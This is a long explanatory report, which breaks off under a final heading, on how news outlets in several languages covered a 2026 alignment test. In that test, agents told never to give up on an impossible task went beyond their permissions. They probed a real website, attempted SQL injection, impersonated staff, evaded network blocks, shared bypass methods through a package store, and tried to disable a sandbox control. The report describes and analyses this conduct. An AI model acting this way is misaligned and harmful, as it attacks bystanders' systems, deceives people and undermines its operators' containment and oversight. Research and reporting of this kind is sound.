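# International press coverage of the Trajectory Labs Gemini agent incident, November 2026

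## What Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI reported

In October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit the public website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agents were part of a test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, which said they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Their task was impossible because Trajectory Labs had told them to find the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Both organisations published reports in November, and news sites in several languages covered them, some under headlines about AI out of control.

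Epoch AI, whose website was the target, gave its account in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The summary lists three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and says they accessed no private data. *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026; roughly "Google Gemini 4 Argon safety test out of control") relayed the account of Trajectory Labs, the tester, to Chinese readers. The technology site IT Home wrote the article, and the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) carried it. Krzysztof Sulikowski's Polish article for Geekweek Interia, *Niewinny asystent?* ("An innocent assistant?"), cites both organisations. Most of the detail about the tests comes from these two articles, which may contain errors introduced in summary or translation, such as a missing unit or steps in the wrong order.

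Trajectory Labs suspended its testing on 2 November, according to Geekweek Interia, and the Chinese article appeared on 17 November, so the company's report came out between those dates. Epoch AI's report was public by the morning of 18 November, when the Polish article cited it.

### The organisations, the model and the benchmark

Trajectory Labs is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The longer heading of Epoch AI's report describes the company's work as "a third-party alignment evaluation". An alignment evaluation assesses whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, rather than how capable it is. "Third-party" means the evaluator is independent of the developer, in this case Google.

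Epoch AI also does evaluations, though mostly of capability. It runs benchmarks (standard sets of tasks on which models can be compared) and collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. The 23 October issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, for example, included an experiment in which six AI models attempted eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work, and a batch of reviews grading other people's benchmarks as sound or flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The same issue listed Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's overall scale of model ability, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a little behind the two joint leaders. If Trajectory Labs has identified the model correctly, Gemini 4 Argon was probing Epoch AI's website that same month.

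IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported on 1 October that Google had begun a restricted rollout of the model to selected cyber defenders and partners, and was holding back wider access until it had done more safety and performance testing. Geekweek Interia dates the model's release to 13 October. Trajectory Labs seems to have used the released version, because its later advice to other testers explicitly covers publicly released models. If so, no agent in the test could have reached Epoch AI's site before 13 October, and less than three weeks passed between the first probe and the suspension.

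FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems and their answers private, since a model trained on them could score well without doing any mathematics. Epoch AI is therefore the obvious place to look for the official answers, but outsiders cannot access most of them.

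Epoch AI had tested Google's models on FrontierMath before. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a full manual run of an earlier model through the benchmark and reports that Deep Think several times cited mathematical literature that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. Many people would expect a language model to fabricate when it lacks what it needs. In the retellings of Trajectory Labs' report, the agents instead looked for the missing answers where real ones would be.

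### The design of the test

Trajectory Labs gave the agents an impossible task, ordered them to keep going, and left the model provider's safeguards on. According to Geekweek Interia, the company repeatedly told the agents that they must "NEVER" give up and "NEVER" stop. 凤凰网 reports that the aim was to find out whether the model would break through safety limits to finish its task.

The testers chose an impossible task because an agent that solves a solvable problem shows little about how it behaves when honest work fails. Given an impossible one, the agent can correctly report that the problems do not exist, invent something, or keep searching until the only places left are ones it has no permission to enter. The order never to give up discourages the first option, so the design pushes agents toward the behaviour the testers wanted to observe. Psychologists and security testers often use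 such designs, which are a reasonable way to learn whether a behaviour can occur at all but a poor way to learn how often it would occur in ordinary use, where few users give orders of that kind. Trajectory Labs stressed that it never instructed the agents to break into a website or pose as employees, which leaves open how far the order itself produced the conduct.

Customers' software sends requests to a model such as Gemini and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), where the provider can add protections. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for several layers of safeguards, including the model's training, safeguards at inference time (while the model is producing output), and monitoring after launch together with action against the accounts of customers who break the rules. The Chinese retelling mentions only API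 safety protections, which most naturally refers to the inference-time safeguards, added to whatever caution the model learned in training.

Trajectory Labs was studying how the model behaved with these protections on, but they were also the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers. An experimenter should not rely on a barrier to protect bystanders before knowing whether it works. 凤凰网 reports that the company later acknowledged relying too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards and adding no further measures of its own.

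### The live site

The first round ran against Epoch AI's real website. According to 凤凰网, about 40 of the agents began probing the site, so they must have had access to the open internet. They were looking for administrators' account names and passwords, and for evaluation logs, which record how models have performed on a benchmark. Both make sense as steps toward the task, since a password might open the private part of the site and a log might contain answers.

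Some agents also attempted SQL injection, which means entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text, to try to make its database run them. The technique is old, and well-built sites have standard defences against it.

According to the Chinese article, Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and set up what it called an "agent hotline", a channel through which the agents could message its staff directly. The hotline suggests that someone at Epoch AI had already worked out that the visitors were AI agents. It was also a good way to gather evidence, since messages from the agents could reveal much more about what they wanted than server logs. Over the next three hours the agents sent 487 messages. Some purported to come from real Epoch AI employees, an impersonation that the staff receiving them were well placed to spot. In others the agent claimed to be an engineer and asked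 for information about the benchmark.

The article reports that the agents made 36,411 requests in the same three hours, or more than three a second. It says the requests went to an interface that "researchers" had set up in advance, but does not identify the researchers or make clear what the interface was. If it was the hotline, most of the traffic went to a channel that Epoch AI had opened for the purpose, and the figure cannot be used as a count of attacks on the website. If it was something else, such as a decoy, the figure would need a different interpretation. A request is also a small unit, since one visit to a web page can generate dozens.

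凤凰网 describes no successful break-in at this stage, and Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data in any of the events.

Trajectory Labs informed Epoch AI of the unauthorised activity the next morning. By then, Epoch AI had already spotted the agents, built a channel for them and collected three hours of messages. The article leaves out when Trajectory Labs' own staff first noticed the activity. They may have watched it live and taken until morning to decide what to do, or found it the next day while reading the night's transcripts. The two possibilities reflect differently on the company's supervision. According to the article, Trajectory Labs had not asked for Epoch AI's consent beforehand, which the company listed among the faults in its procedure.

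### The local copy

The two organisations then agreed to leave the real website alone and run further tests on a local copy that the testers controlled. The agreement gave Epoch AI, an unwitting target in the first round, a say in how the next one would run.

凤凰网 reports that some of the agents detected that they were dealing with an imitation, looked for the real site and connected to it again, although a redirect should have sent all such traffic to the copy. The researchers blocked the route that the agents were using, and the agents found another. Trajectory Labs then changed its network settings to forbid direct connections to Epoch AI's site, after which one agent obtained the site's content indirectly, through an outside service. Blocking individual routes works only if the person who lists them has thought of every one, and an agent instructed never to stop has plenty of time to find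 a route that was missed.

Success in this round therefore has a narrower meaning than it might seem. The agents did get round the network blocks, more than once, and they did reach the live site after both organisations had agreed that they should not. What they got there, as far as the retelling goes, was web pages. Much of Epoch AI's site is open to any member of the public. Reaching a public page by a forbidden route is a failure of the tester's containment, and a serious one, but it does not breach the site's security. (Whether "escape" is the right word for it is a dispute that the news coverage took up in its own way.)

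The test included an imitation of Epoch AI's website, with weaknesses planted to see whether agents would exploit them. One agent found a way past its restrictions and shared the method with a second, which used it to obtain login details and open a page with them. The Chinese article seems to mean that both the login details and the page belonged to the imitation, though it could be misread as saying that the agents logged in to Epoch AI's real systems. Some agents also tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, but the article does not report whether any succeeded.

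The agents shared the tip through a store of software packages. Technical analysis showed that they had turned the store into something like a message board, where they exchanged ways of getting around restrictions. Geekweek Interia also reports this and credits the discovery to Trajectory Labs' researchers. The board was found through technical analysis, which suggests that nobody had noticed it while it was in use.

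The message board makes it harder to draw general conclusions from the test. If the forty agents had worked separately, the test would have amounted to roughly forty trials, and thirty agents attacking a login page would have been decent evidence of a general tendency in the model. Because the agents read one another's notes, one agent's discovery could affect the behaviour of all the others, so the test was closer to a single trial. The Chinese article does not break its account down by agent, and often refers only to "some agents" or "one agent". This is enough to establish that the model can behave in these ways under these conditions, but it is harder to tell how strongly it is inclined to do so.

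### The isolated environment and the end of testing

For the last round, Trajectory Labs moved the agents into a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. The sandbox had no internet connection, and the company wanted to see whether the behaviour would change. According to 凤凰网, the agents still tried to switch off a control that restricted their network access.

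The control was simulated and had no network behind it, so switching it off could not have connected the agents to anything. The attempt is still informative, and in one respect it is clearer evidence than the events of the earlier rounds. On the live site, an agent could move gradually from reading pages to probing them, with no clear boundary between the two. An attempt to disable a device whose only function is to restrict access is much harder to explain innocently. However, some agents in the previous round recognised an imitation website as an imitation, and such agents may also be able to recognise a mock control. An agent that believes an exercise is staged may behave differently from one that believes it is real, and the article does not establish which was the case here. It also does not report whether any attempt to disable the device worked.

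Geekweek Interia also mentions attempts to disable blocks in isolated environments, and says that all the tests were suspended afterwards, on 2 November. The agreement between the Polish and Chinese articles is mildly reassuring about their accuracy, but it is not independent confirmation, since both ultimately rest on the same reports.

According to a translated report by 凤凰网, Trajectory Labs wrote that tests of capable agents can easily affect real systems and people, and that the industry has no common standard for running them safely. It advised other researchers who test for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what developers and users intend) to use fully isolated sandboxes, even when the model is already public and even when the test is unrelated to cybersecurity. The last point reflects the company's own experience, since its test posed a question about mathematics answers and the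 agents hacked while searching for a solution. Trajectory Labs added that it had begun drafting safety standards for such experiments.

### What each organisation could see

Trajectory Labs ran the agents and Epoch AI owned a website they contacted, so their accounts differ. A company that runs agents knows what it told them, how many there were and which model it paid for, and it can read the transcripts of their actions. It cannot see what happens inside the machines the agents contact, beyond what those machines send back. A website owner's server records show which requests came in, when, and how the site answered, but not the instructions behind a request or whether the traffic came from forty agents or one busy program. If an agent fetches a page through an outside service, the records may show a visit from that service. Epoch AI could learn about the message board and the isolated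 sandbox only from what Trajectory Labs described.

The accounts agree on the main facts. Agents under Trajectory Labs' control probed Epoch AI's website in October, attempted exploits and impersonated staff. Neither organisation had an obvious motive to invent this, and Trajectory Labs, as the tester, had good reason to wish it had not happened.

Only Epoch AI's records can show whether anything leaked. Epoch AI has an interest in reporting that nothing did, because its benchmark depends on secrecy. But nothing in the retellings of Trajectory Labs' account contradicts the statement that the agents accessed no private data. The theft of credentials, the one episode that seems to contradict it, happened on the deliberately vulnerable version of the site.

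Trajectory Labs, which was in a position to know, identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI, the target, said it had not independently verified which models were involved, Geekweek Interia reports. This is ordinary care, not a sign that Epoch AI disputes the account, since a web request looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Google could presumably check, because requests through its API pass through its systems.

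Epoch AI counts three October events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. These don't fully match the three rounds of testing in the Chinese retelling, because the last round took place in a sandbox with no internet connection, where agents could not have probed the site. Epoch AI may be counting the first round and two of the later returns to the live site. In that case all three events involved the live site, two of them after the tester had undertaken to keep the agents away. Or it may have included the sandbox test because Trajectory Labs had told it about that test, and described the three together loosely in its summary. In that case only two of the events involved the live site.

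## How the story spread from the reports to the news sites

At least one of the news sites took the story from another news site instead of the two reports, and others probably did the same. The clearest case is Punto Informatico's Italian article *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* ("Gemini 4 Argon agents can get around restrictions"). At the end, Luca Colantuoni names a single source, Bleeping Computer, an American computer security news site. Judging by its address, the page he links to is presumably headlined "Gemini AI agents repeatedly bypassed safeguards to attack real website".

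### The known articles

Besides the Italian article, there are two in Chinese and one in Polish. IT Home's article and the copy on Phoenix (凤凰网) count as one, because the text reached Phoenix through Dafeng Hao, the portal's platform for outside contributors. According to a notice under the article, a user uploaded it and the portal only provides storage, so Phoenix's editors may never have looked at it.

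The other Chinese item is *Gemini 4 Argon智能体被曝绕过安全限制攻击真实网站* (2026; roughly "Gemini 4 Argon agents reported to have bypassed safety limits and attacked a real website"), a four-sentence newsflash from DoNews, which covers technology and business. According to a disclaimer under the text, an AI model generated the newsflash automatically and it is for reference only.

Krzysztof Sulikowski's Polish article could easily be counted twice because it has more than one title. The social media title begins *Niewinny asystent?*, while the browser title is *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy* ("Gemini got out of control. Researchers had to stop the tests").

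| Outlet | Country | Language | Date (November 2026) | Author | Sources named or linked | Kind of outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeping Computer | United States | English | Probably 16, no later than 17 | Not known | Not known | Computer security news site |
| Punto Informatico | Italy | Italian | 17 | Luca Colantuoni | Bleeping Computer (linked) | Technology news site |
| IT Home, copied by 凤凰网 | China | Chinese | 17 | No personal byline | Trajectory Labs' report and blog post | Technology news site; general portal |
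| DoNews | China | Chinese | 17 | AI model | None | Technology and business news site |
| Geekweek Interia | Poland | Polish | 18 | Krzysztof Sulikowski | "Published reports"; Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Technology section of a general portal |

The table includes Bleeping Computer because Colantuoni links to it. Traces in the Italian, Chinese and Polish texts suggest that it was the source of the other articles, but these texts have not been compared side by side with the English one.

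### Timing

Epoch AI's report was online by Saturday 14 November. The earliest of the dated articles appeared on Tuesday the 17th. DoNews published its newsflash at 17:53 Beijing time (10:53 in Rome), and the Phoenix copy of IT Home's article followed about a minute later. Sulikowski's article was online by 9:22 the next morning in Poland. All four articles therefore came out within about a day and a half of each other, at least two days after Epoch AI's report went online.

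The articles were published so close together that the journalists probably didn't each find the reports separately. Something seems to have prompted them all at about the same time, and an article on a widely read security site could well have done so. The Chinese articles were online before 5 a.m. New York time, so if they are based on Bleeping Computer's English article, that article most likely appeared on Monday 16 November.

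However, if Trajectory Labs published its own report as late as the 16th, that report could have prompted the coverage, with every journalist reading it directly. Part of the delay may also be due to the weekend, when small technology sites publish less.

### Signs of a common source

Colantuoni links to what he says is his source for the story. He does not link to either of the two reports.

IT Home's source is harder to identify. The article attributes the figures to Trajectory Labs' report, quotes the company's blog post twice in Chinese translation, and mentions no other news organisation. The writer may have read both documents, but news sites that rewrite a foreign article often cite the documents behind it without citing the article itself. The article introduces the test's purpose with 据IT之家了解 ("as IT Home understands"), which gives no source. The English terms in brackets, "agent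 hotline" and "misalignment", show that the writer had an English text, but not whose it was.

The Italian and Chinese articles tell the middle of the story in the same order, starting with the agents' recognition of the local copy, then the outside web-reading service, then the message board. Most of this agreement is not evidence of copying, because each step was a response to the one before, and any sensible account would put them in that order.

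The message board is the exception, because agents may have been using it during several of the earlier steps and a writer could have put it almost anywhere. Colantuoni and IT Home both put it right after the web-reading service. This is a small coincidence, and Trajectory Labs' report may well have the same order.

The wording is more suggestive. Colantuoni opens with agents that repeatedly tried to access a public site "usando metodi non autorizzati" ("using unauthorised methods"). IT Home opens with agents that repeatedly used unauthorised means to access the systems of a real organisation. A journalist writing independently could have said that the agents hacked, attacked or probed a website, or tried to steal from it. Two journalists in different countries both chose a rather stiff description, the repeated use of unauthorised methods to gain access, so they were probably translating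 the same English sentence or two very similar ones.

Sulikowski's Polish article and IT Home's Chinese one also describe the purpose of the test in nearly the same way, and both specify that the API safeguards were on. Sulikowski prints the order never to give up with NEVER in capitals, presumably as the testers typed it, so he had either Trajectory Labs' report or an article that quoted it closely.

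Neither Colantuoni's article nor IT Home's can be simply a translation of the other, because each gives figures that the other lacks. Colantuoni mentions 80 agents and ten non-existent problems, and neither number is in IT Home's article. IT Home's own figures, including its count of about 40 agents, are missing from his. Both writers must therefore have had access to a fuller account. Their counts of agents may both be right, since Colantuoni counts the agents that the researchers used and IT Home counts those that began probing the site. The counts would agree if about half of the agents did so. One of the writers may also have made a mistake.

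Shared mistakes would be much better evidence, because two writers can take the same correct figure from different places but are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. Editors of ancient texts use shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. The Italian and Chinese articles have no obvious mistake in common. If an error in Bleeping Computer's article also appeared in IT Home's but not in Trajectory Labs' report, it would almost settle whether IT Home drew on Bleeping Computer.

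The DoNews newsflash looks more like a summary of IT Home's article than of Bleeping Computer's English one, because it places the tests in November, although they took place in October. IT Home's article, published on 17 November, calls the experiment recent without dating it, and a language model summarising it could easily fill in the wrong month. Colantuoni, working from Bleeping Computer, correctly gives late October, so the English article probably included the date.

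The rest of the DoNews newsflash also suggests that it was based on IT Home's article. Every fact in it appears in that article, and both describe the agents' targets as administrator passwords, logs and "other sensitive information". DoNews published slightly before the Phoenix copy of the article appeared, but that copy is a repost, and IT Home's original may have been online earlier. The exception is the DoNews headline, which mentions bypassed safety limits and an attack on a real website and is closer to Bleeping Computer's headline than to IT Home's. The model may have had both texts, or may have produced an obvious headline by itself.

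Neither Colantuoni nor IT Home mentions that Trajectory Labs suspended its tests, that Epoch AI had not verified which models were involved, or that Epoch AI found no access to private data. The Italian article is short, so its omissions mean little. IT Home's article is long enough to mention a CAPTCHA but omits all three facts, so its writer probably hadn't read Epoch AI's report.

Sulikowski's article does include the suspension and Epoch AI's caution about the models. He refers to "published reports", so he may have read both. Bleeping Computer may also have covered both, in which case he kept more of its article than the others did. His article seems the least likely of the four to depend entirely on someone else's summary.

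On this evidence, the Italian article relies on Bleeping Computer, and the longer Chinese one probably does too. DoNews probably relies on IT Home. The Polish article could have come by either route.

Agreement among these articles is therefore weak evidence that a detail is correct. When Colantuoni and IT Home both report that the agents found a second IP address (the numerical address of a server) for the real site, both may be relying on translations of one journalist's summary of one company's report. If Bleeping Computer described the events as an attack, the Italian and Chinese articles could also repeat that word without their writers having decided that it was right.

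### Original reporting

The Italian and Chinese articles show no sign that their writers contacted anyone. IT Home's quotations come from the blog post, and DoNews has none. Colantuoni reports that Google had been informed but that it was not known whether the company had improved its protections. He doesn't say who informed Google or mention asking the company anything.

The lack of a comment from Google in these articles is therefore not evidence that it declined to give one. Bleeping Computer may have contacted the company, and the news site's article may be the source of the remark that Google had been informed. Sulikowski, too, attributes the experts' findings to published documents, not interviews.

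This is ordinary practice for short technology news and does not make the articles inaccurate, but it left the journalists with no independent way to check what the two organisations had written about themselves. If they had emailed Trajectory Labs, for instance, they might have learned whether 80 or 40 agents took part.

### Large news organisations

Limited English-language searches found no article by a large international news organisation about the November incident, though one may exist. News of an incident involving the same family of models had spread quite differently two months earlier.

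On 19 September the American news organisation Axios published an article by Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, which reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during testing. About fourteen hours later the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели ("Arguments of the Week") published *ИИ взламывал запросто взламывал сайты* (2026), a garbled headline about AI easily hacking websites. The article credits the French news agency AFP and reports that Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security, confirmed that Gemini had gained access to several organisations' systems. The incident had happened in May, and Google had discovered it in July.

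A news agency sells its articles to newspapers and broadcasters around the world, and their editors can publish them with little work. AFP's involvement explains how an American company's admission reached a general Russian weekly on the same day. The November story seems to have spread instead through technology sites, whose writers had to find an English text and rewrite it. A story that spreads this way reaches fewer general readers, and each rewrite can drop a qualification.

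Editors also had more reason to run the September story, because Google itself confirmed that its model had entered other organisations' systems. In November the disclosures came from two much smaller organisations, one of which reported that nobody had reached its private data. That may be enough to explain why the agencies passed over the November incident, if they did.

### Limits of the sample

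The one Russian-language search found no article about the November incident. The Russian article and the other relevant results were about the September incident. A single search is far too little to show that the Russian press ignored the story, or how Russian journalists would have framed it.

This report covers only one article in Italian and one in Polish. There was no separate search in either language, and many other technology sites in both countries could have covered the incident. Colantuoni's restraint or Sulikowski's alarm may reflect the writer, the site's habits or the English text he worked from, and two articles are not enough to separate these from national differences. The Chinese articles have the same limitation, since one of them probably derives from the other.

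The searches also tended to favour articles that named the model, the testing company and the benchmark, because they relied on those names. They could easily have missed a newspaper column about "Google's AI" attacking "an American institute". Such articles are likely to be further from the original reports than the ones in the table, so the known coverage may be more careful than the coverage as a whole.

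## Whether the agents "escaped control"

Two of the three titles on Krzysztof Sulikowski's Polish article describe Gemini as slipping out of control. The Chinese site IT Home used a similar expression about the test, not the model. No other known headline uses such wording. Whether it is fair to describe Gemini this way depends on how a reader understands the phrase, which could mean that an agent leaves a closed environment, ignores an order, or cannot be switched off by anyone.

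### The headlines

Epoch AI gave its report two titles. The long one places the attempted exploits "during a third-party alignment evaluation". The short one, which appears in browser tabs and on shared links, omits this phrase, so it lacks some of the same context as the press coverage. A reader who saw only the short title would not learn that the agents were part of a test. Both titles do include the word "attempted". An exploit is a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an attempted one may well fail.

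The technology magazine PCGuia published a Portuguese article on 18 November, Tróia's *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança* (2026). It brings the number of known articles with visible headlines to five. The translations in the table stay close to the original wording.

| Source | Title | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI agents attempted exploits on our website | (English original) |
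| Geekweek Interia, on the page | Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Agent zrobi wszystko, by osiągnąć cel | Gemini slipped out from under control. An agent will do everything to reach its goal |
| Geekweek Interia, browser tab | Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy | Gemini slipped out from under control. Researchers had to stop the tests |
| Geekweek Interia, social media | Niewinny asystent? Gemini podszywał się pod ludzi i próbował wykraść dane | An innocent assistant? Gemini passed itself off as people and tried to steal data |
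| Punto Informatico | Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni | Gemini 4 Argon agents can get round the restrictions |
| IT Home | 谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控：40个AI智能体擅自攻击真实网站，还互相分享漏洞 | Google Gemini 4 Argon safety test out of control: 40 AI agents attack real website without permission, and share vulnerabilities with one another |
| DoNews | Gemini 4 Argon智能体被曝绕过安全限制攻击真实网站 | Gemini 4 Argon agents revealed to have got round safety limits and attacked real website |
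| Tróia | Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança | Gemini 4 Argon tries to break into real site during security tests |

Of the three Polish titles, the social media one is the closest in content to Epoch AI's summary, although its question about an innocent assistant makes it look the most sensational. Both the title and the summary describe the agents as impersonating staff, and "tried to steal data" is a fair description of a search for administrators' passwords. The two titles that describe Gemini as out of control give the reader a judgement and very few facts.

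IT Home, DoNews and Tróia all call the website "real", as Bleeping Computer presumably did in English. The word is odd in a report of attempted hacking, since few readers would imagine that the website was fake, but it comes naturally to someone who knows that such tests normally use imitations. This shared wording is a small sign that Tróia's article also goes back to Bleeping Computer.

Tróia kept both the attempt ("tenta") and the tests. His summary mentions "testes independentes" ("independent tests"), the closest any headline or summary comes to Epoch AI's "third-party". In a longer title on the page, the agents also "ignoram limites de segurança" ("ignore safety limits"). Colantuoni left the test out of his headline and wrote about what the agents can do ("possono"), which turns the result of one experiment into a general statement about the model. The Polish "will do everything" generalises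 much further. None of the headlines includes the order never to give up.

### The idioms

*Wymknąć się* means to slip out or slip away, and *spod kontroli* means "from under control". Polish speakers routinely use the whole phrase for fires, debts and epidemics, which have no intentions. In ordinary use it is therefore weaker than a word-for-word translation suggests. It describes a real and completed loss of control but doesn't imply a plot. *Kontrola* is also the everyday word for an inspection, so the phrase faintly suggests slipping away from supervision. People don't notice the image of slipping away when the phrase describes a fire, but they do when it describes Gemini, because an AI agent can at least look like something that wants to get out.

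Sulikowski's article uses the phrase in two titles, the summary, the first sentence and the picture caption. His grammar is less dramatic, because it treats the agents as things. Polish has two plurals for *agent*, and he uses *agenty*, which is for things, rather than *agenci*, which is for people such as spies or estate agents. He also calls them "programy" ("programs").

The Russian выйти из-под контроля ("go out from under control") has the same structure and much the same range. Its verb is the ordinary word for leaving and, unlike the Polish verb, does not imply stealth. In August the weekly Аргументы и Факты ("Arguments and Facts") used a noun form of the phrase in a headline about a record number of "exits" from control by AI agents. Judging by the summary, those exits were attempts to harm users, so the idiom can be used loosely. The known coverage of the Trajectory Labs tests includes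 nothing in Russian.

The Italian phrase *fuori controllo* ("out of control") describes a state, so a car, a crowd or public spending can be *fuori controllo* without having escaped from anywhere. Colantuoni never uses the phrase. He uses the much milder verb *aggirare*, which means to go round something, such as an obstacle or an awkward law.

The Chinese word 失控 in IT Home's headline literally means "lose control" and is commonly used of vehicles, tempers and epidemics. Grammatically, it applies to 安全测试 ("safety test"), so the headline describes the experiment as out of control. A later word in the headline, 擅自, is harsher in one respect, because it comes close to an accusation of disobedience. It describes acting without the permission one should have sought, as when a soldier leaves a post.

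The English word "rogue" is stronger than any of these. It describes someone or something that has broken away from a group or authority, such as a dangerous elephant that lives apart from the herd or a trader who places bets the bank has not authorised. When applied to people, it usually implies that they chose to break away. "Escape" requires somewhere to escape from and normally means that the attempt succeeded. Neither word appears in a known headline about the Trajectory Labs tests.

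The word "escaped" appeared in September in the headline of Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026). A Russian counterpart, Antipov's *Gemini самостоятельно вышла из полигона и взломала три реальные компании* (2026), described Gemini as leaving a test range by itself. Both writers attributed the incident to an error in the set-up, so a headline writer may use "escaped" even when someone's mistake left the environment open.

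In the November coverage, the closest wording to "escaped control" is in Sulikowski's first paragraph, which lists "uciekania ze środowiska testowego" ("escaping from the test environment") among the methods the agents resorted to. *Uciekać* is the ordinary Polish verb for running away, and unlike the idiom about control, the phrase is specific enough to check.

### Four meanings of "escaped control"

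An agent could escape control by leaving a sandbox, disobeying an instruction, getting past blocks, or carrying on when its operators tried to stop it. The agents' behavior on these points differed between the three rounds of testing.

| Meaning | Live site | Local copy | Isolated sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a sandbox | No, the agents had internet access | Partly, they left the copy for the live site | No |
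| Disobeyed an instruction | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Got past blocks | Tried, with no known success | Yes, several times | Tried, result not known |
| Operators could not stop them | No sign of it | Single blocks failed, but the testers could still end the test | No |

Colantuoni reports that in the first round the agents were free to visit Epoch AI's site to look for answers, so they had no sandbox to escape. The British government's AI Security Institute denied on the same grounds that a model had escaped its sandbox in an incident during its own tests earlier in the year, saying it had intentionally permitted internet access, CyberScoop reported.

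The local copy of Epoch AI's website is a harder case. The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into a server's numerical address. The testers had changed the entry for Epoch AI so that agents requesting the site by name would reach the copy. According to IT Home, some agents looked up the real address and connected to it directly. This was possible only because the testers had left the agents' machines connected to the internet.

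These agents left the area that the two organisations had agreed on, so Sulikowski's "escaping" is defensible if he meant this episode. But a reader would probably picture much better containment than there was. The AI-generated DoNews text, in which the agents evade 隔离措施 ("isolation measures"), has the same problem, because a machine that can reach the internet is not isolated. Only the last round had real isolation, and the attempt there to switch off a simulated network control was at most an attempted escape.

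**Disobeying an instruction.** The agents' known orders were to find the answers and never to stop, and they followed both as far as they could. Colantuoni's subheading, "Gli agenti AI ignorano le istruzioni" ("The AI agents ignore the instructions"), is therefore puzzling. In the text below it, he describes no ignored instruction, only that the agents were permitted to use the site for one purpose and used it for others. He may have meant the restrictions, or he may have cut a rule that Bleeping Computer mentioned. Trajectory Labs said it never told the agents to break in or pose as employees, but this does not show that it forbade them to do so.

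In a looser sense, the agents did disobey. An assistant told to get a document at all costs should understand that burglary is still not allowed, and the agents ignored such unspoken limits from the first round. Perhaps these are what Tróia's "safety limits" refers to. But ignoring what people obviously want is different from defying an order, and here the order pushed the agents to exceed those limits. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in dozens of earlier breaches, in which "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

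One could also treat each new block in the second round as an implicit instruction to keep out, like a locked door. The known articles do not mention anyone explicitly telling the agents to leave the live site alone. If Trajectory Labs did tell them, the case that the agents disobeyed is much stronger, and Colantuoni's subheading may be right.

On the local copy, the agents demonstrably got round the redirect and each network block that followed. Colantuoni's headline about agents that can get round restrictions fits these events well. He also specifies that the content one agent fetched through an outside web-reading service was public, which IT Home does not mention.

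The evidence from the live site is weaker. The known accounts describe no trick that the agents used against Google's safeguards, which may simply have failed to react. Bleeping Computer's "bypassed safeguards" and DoNews's "got round safety limits" both suggest instead that the agents did something to defeat them. The agents did attempt SQL injection against Epoch AI's own defences, but without any reported success.

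The most alarming meaning of "escaped control" is that the agents carried on when the operators tried to stop them. It also has the least support. An agent of this kind needs a new answer from the model for each step, and the model runs on Google's computers, so Trajectory Labs could end a run by sending no more requests. No known account describes a failed attempt to shut the agents down. Trajectory Labs' delay until the next morning in the first round does not show that it was unable to stop them, since its staff may not have been watching. In the second round, the company lost control over where the agents went but could still stop them from running.

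According to the browser title of Sulikowski's article, the researchers "had to" ("musieli") stop the tests. The wording makes the decision sound forced, but the fact that they did stop the tests is evidence against the claim that the agents escaped control. In the article itself, Sulikowski writes more neutrally that the company suspended ("zawiesiła") its experiments.

His opening sentence also puts events in a misleading order. He writes that the agents slipped out of control and repeatedly tried to break into Epoch AI's servers, which suggests that the loss of control came first. In IT Home's fuller account, the attempts on the website came first, when the agents had few restrictions to escape, and the blocks came later.

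### The objection to "rogue"

Two months before the November articles, the British technology writer Glyn Moody objected to this sort of language. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), he called "rogue" one of the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms that are great for clickbait headlines" and complained that it obscures important issues. An anthropomorphism describes something as if it were human.

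Moody took the incidents seriously. The rest of his title is about researchers calling for AI development to slow, and he describes the break-ins and impersonations in detail. One of his complaints is that OpenAI seems to have known about an incident for months without disclosing it. Readers can easily overlook a company decision like that when the story is about a rogue agent.

The Polish titles have the same problem, although they do not use the word "rogue". They describe Gemini as slipping away and present the researchers only as the people who stopped the tests. They leave out that the researchers had set the agents an impossible task involving another organisation's website, without asking that organisation first.

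Moody avoids the word "rogue", but his description is not accurate either. He counts the AI Security Institute's case among three major incidents of agents "evading containment" in their sandboxes, although the institute had said it was not a sandbox escape.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, itself refers to "rogue AI agents", and Euronews used the word the next day in its headline, *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026). The researchers had found no case of agents reaching non-public information, and they applied "rogue" even to aggressive tactics that they considered short of hacking. By that standard, the agents on Epoch AI's site were clearly rogue. The researchers seem to mean little more by the word than aggressive and unauthorised, but general readers who know it from "rogue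 states" and "rogue traders" are likely to think it means something worse.

### The case for the stronger wording

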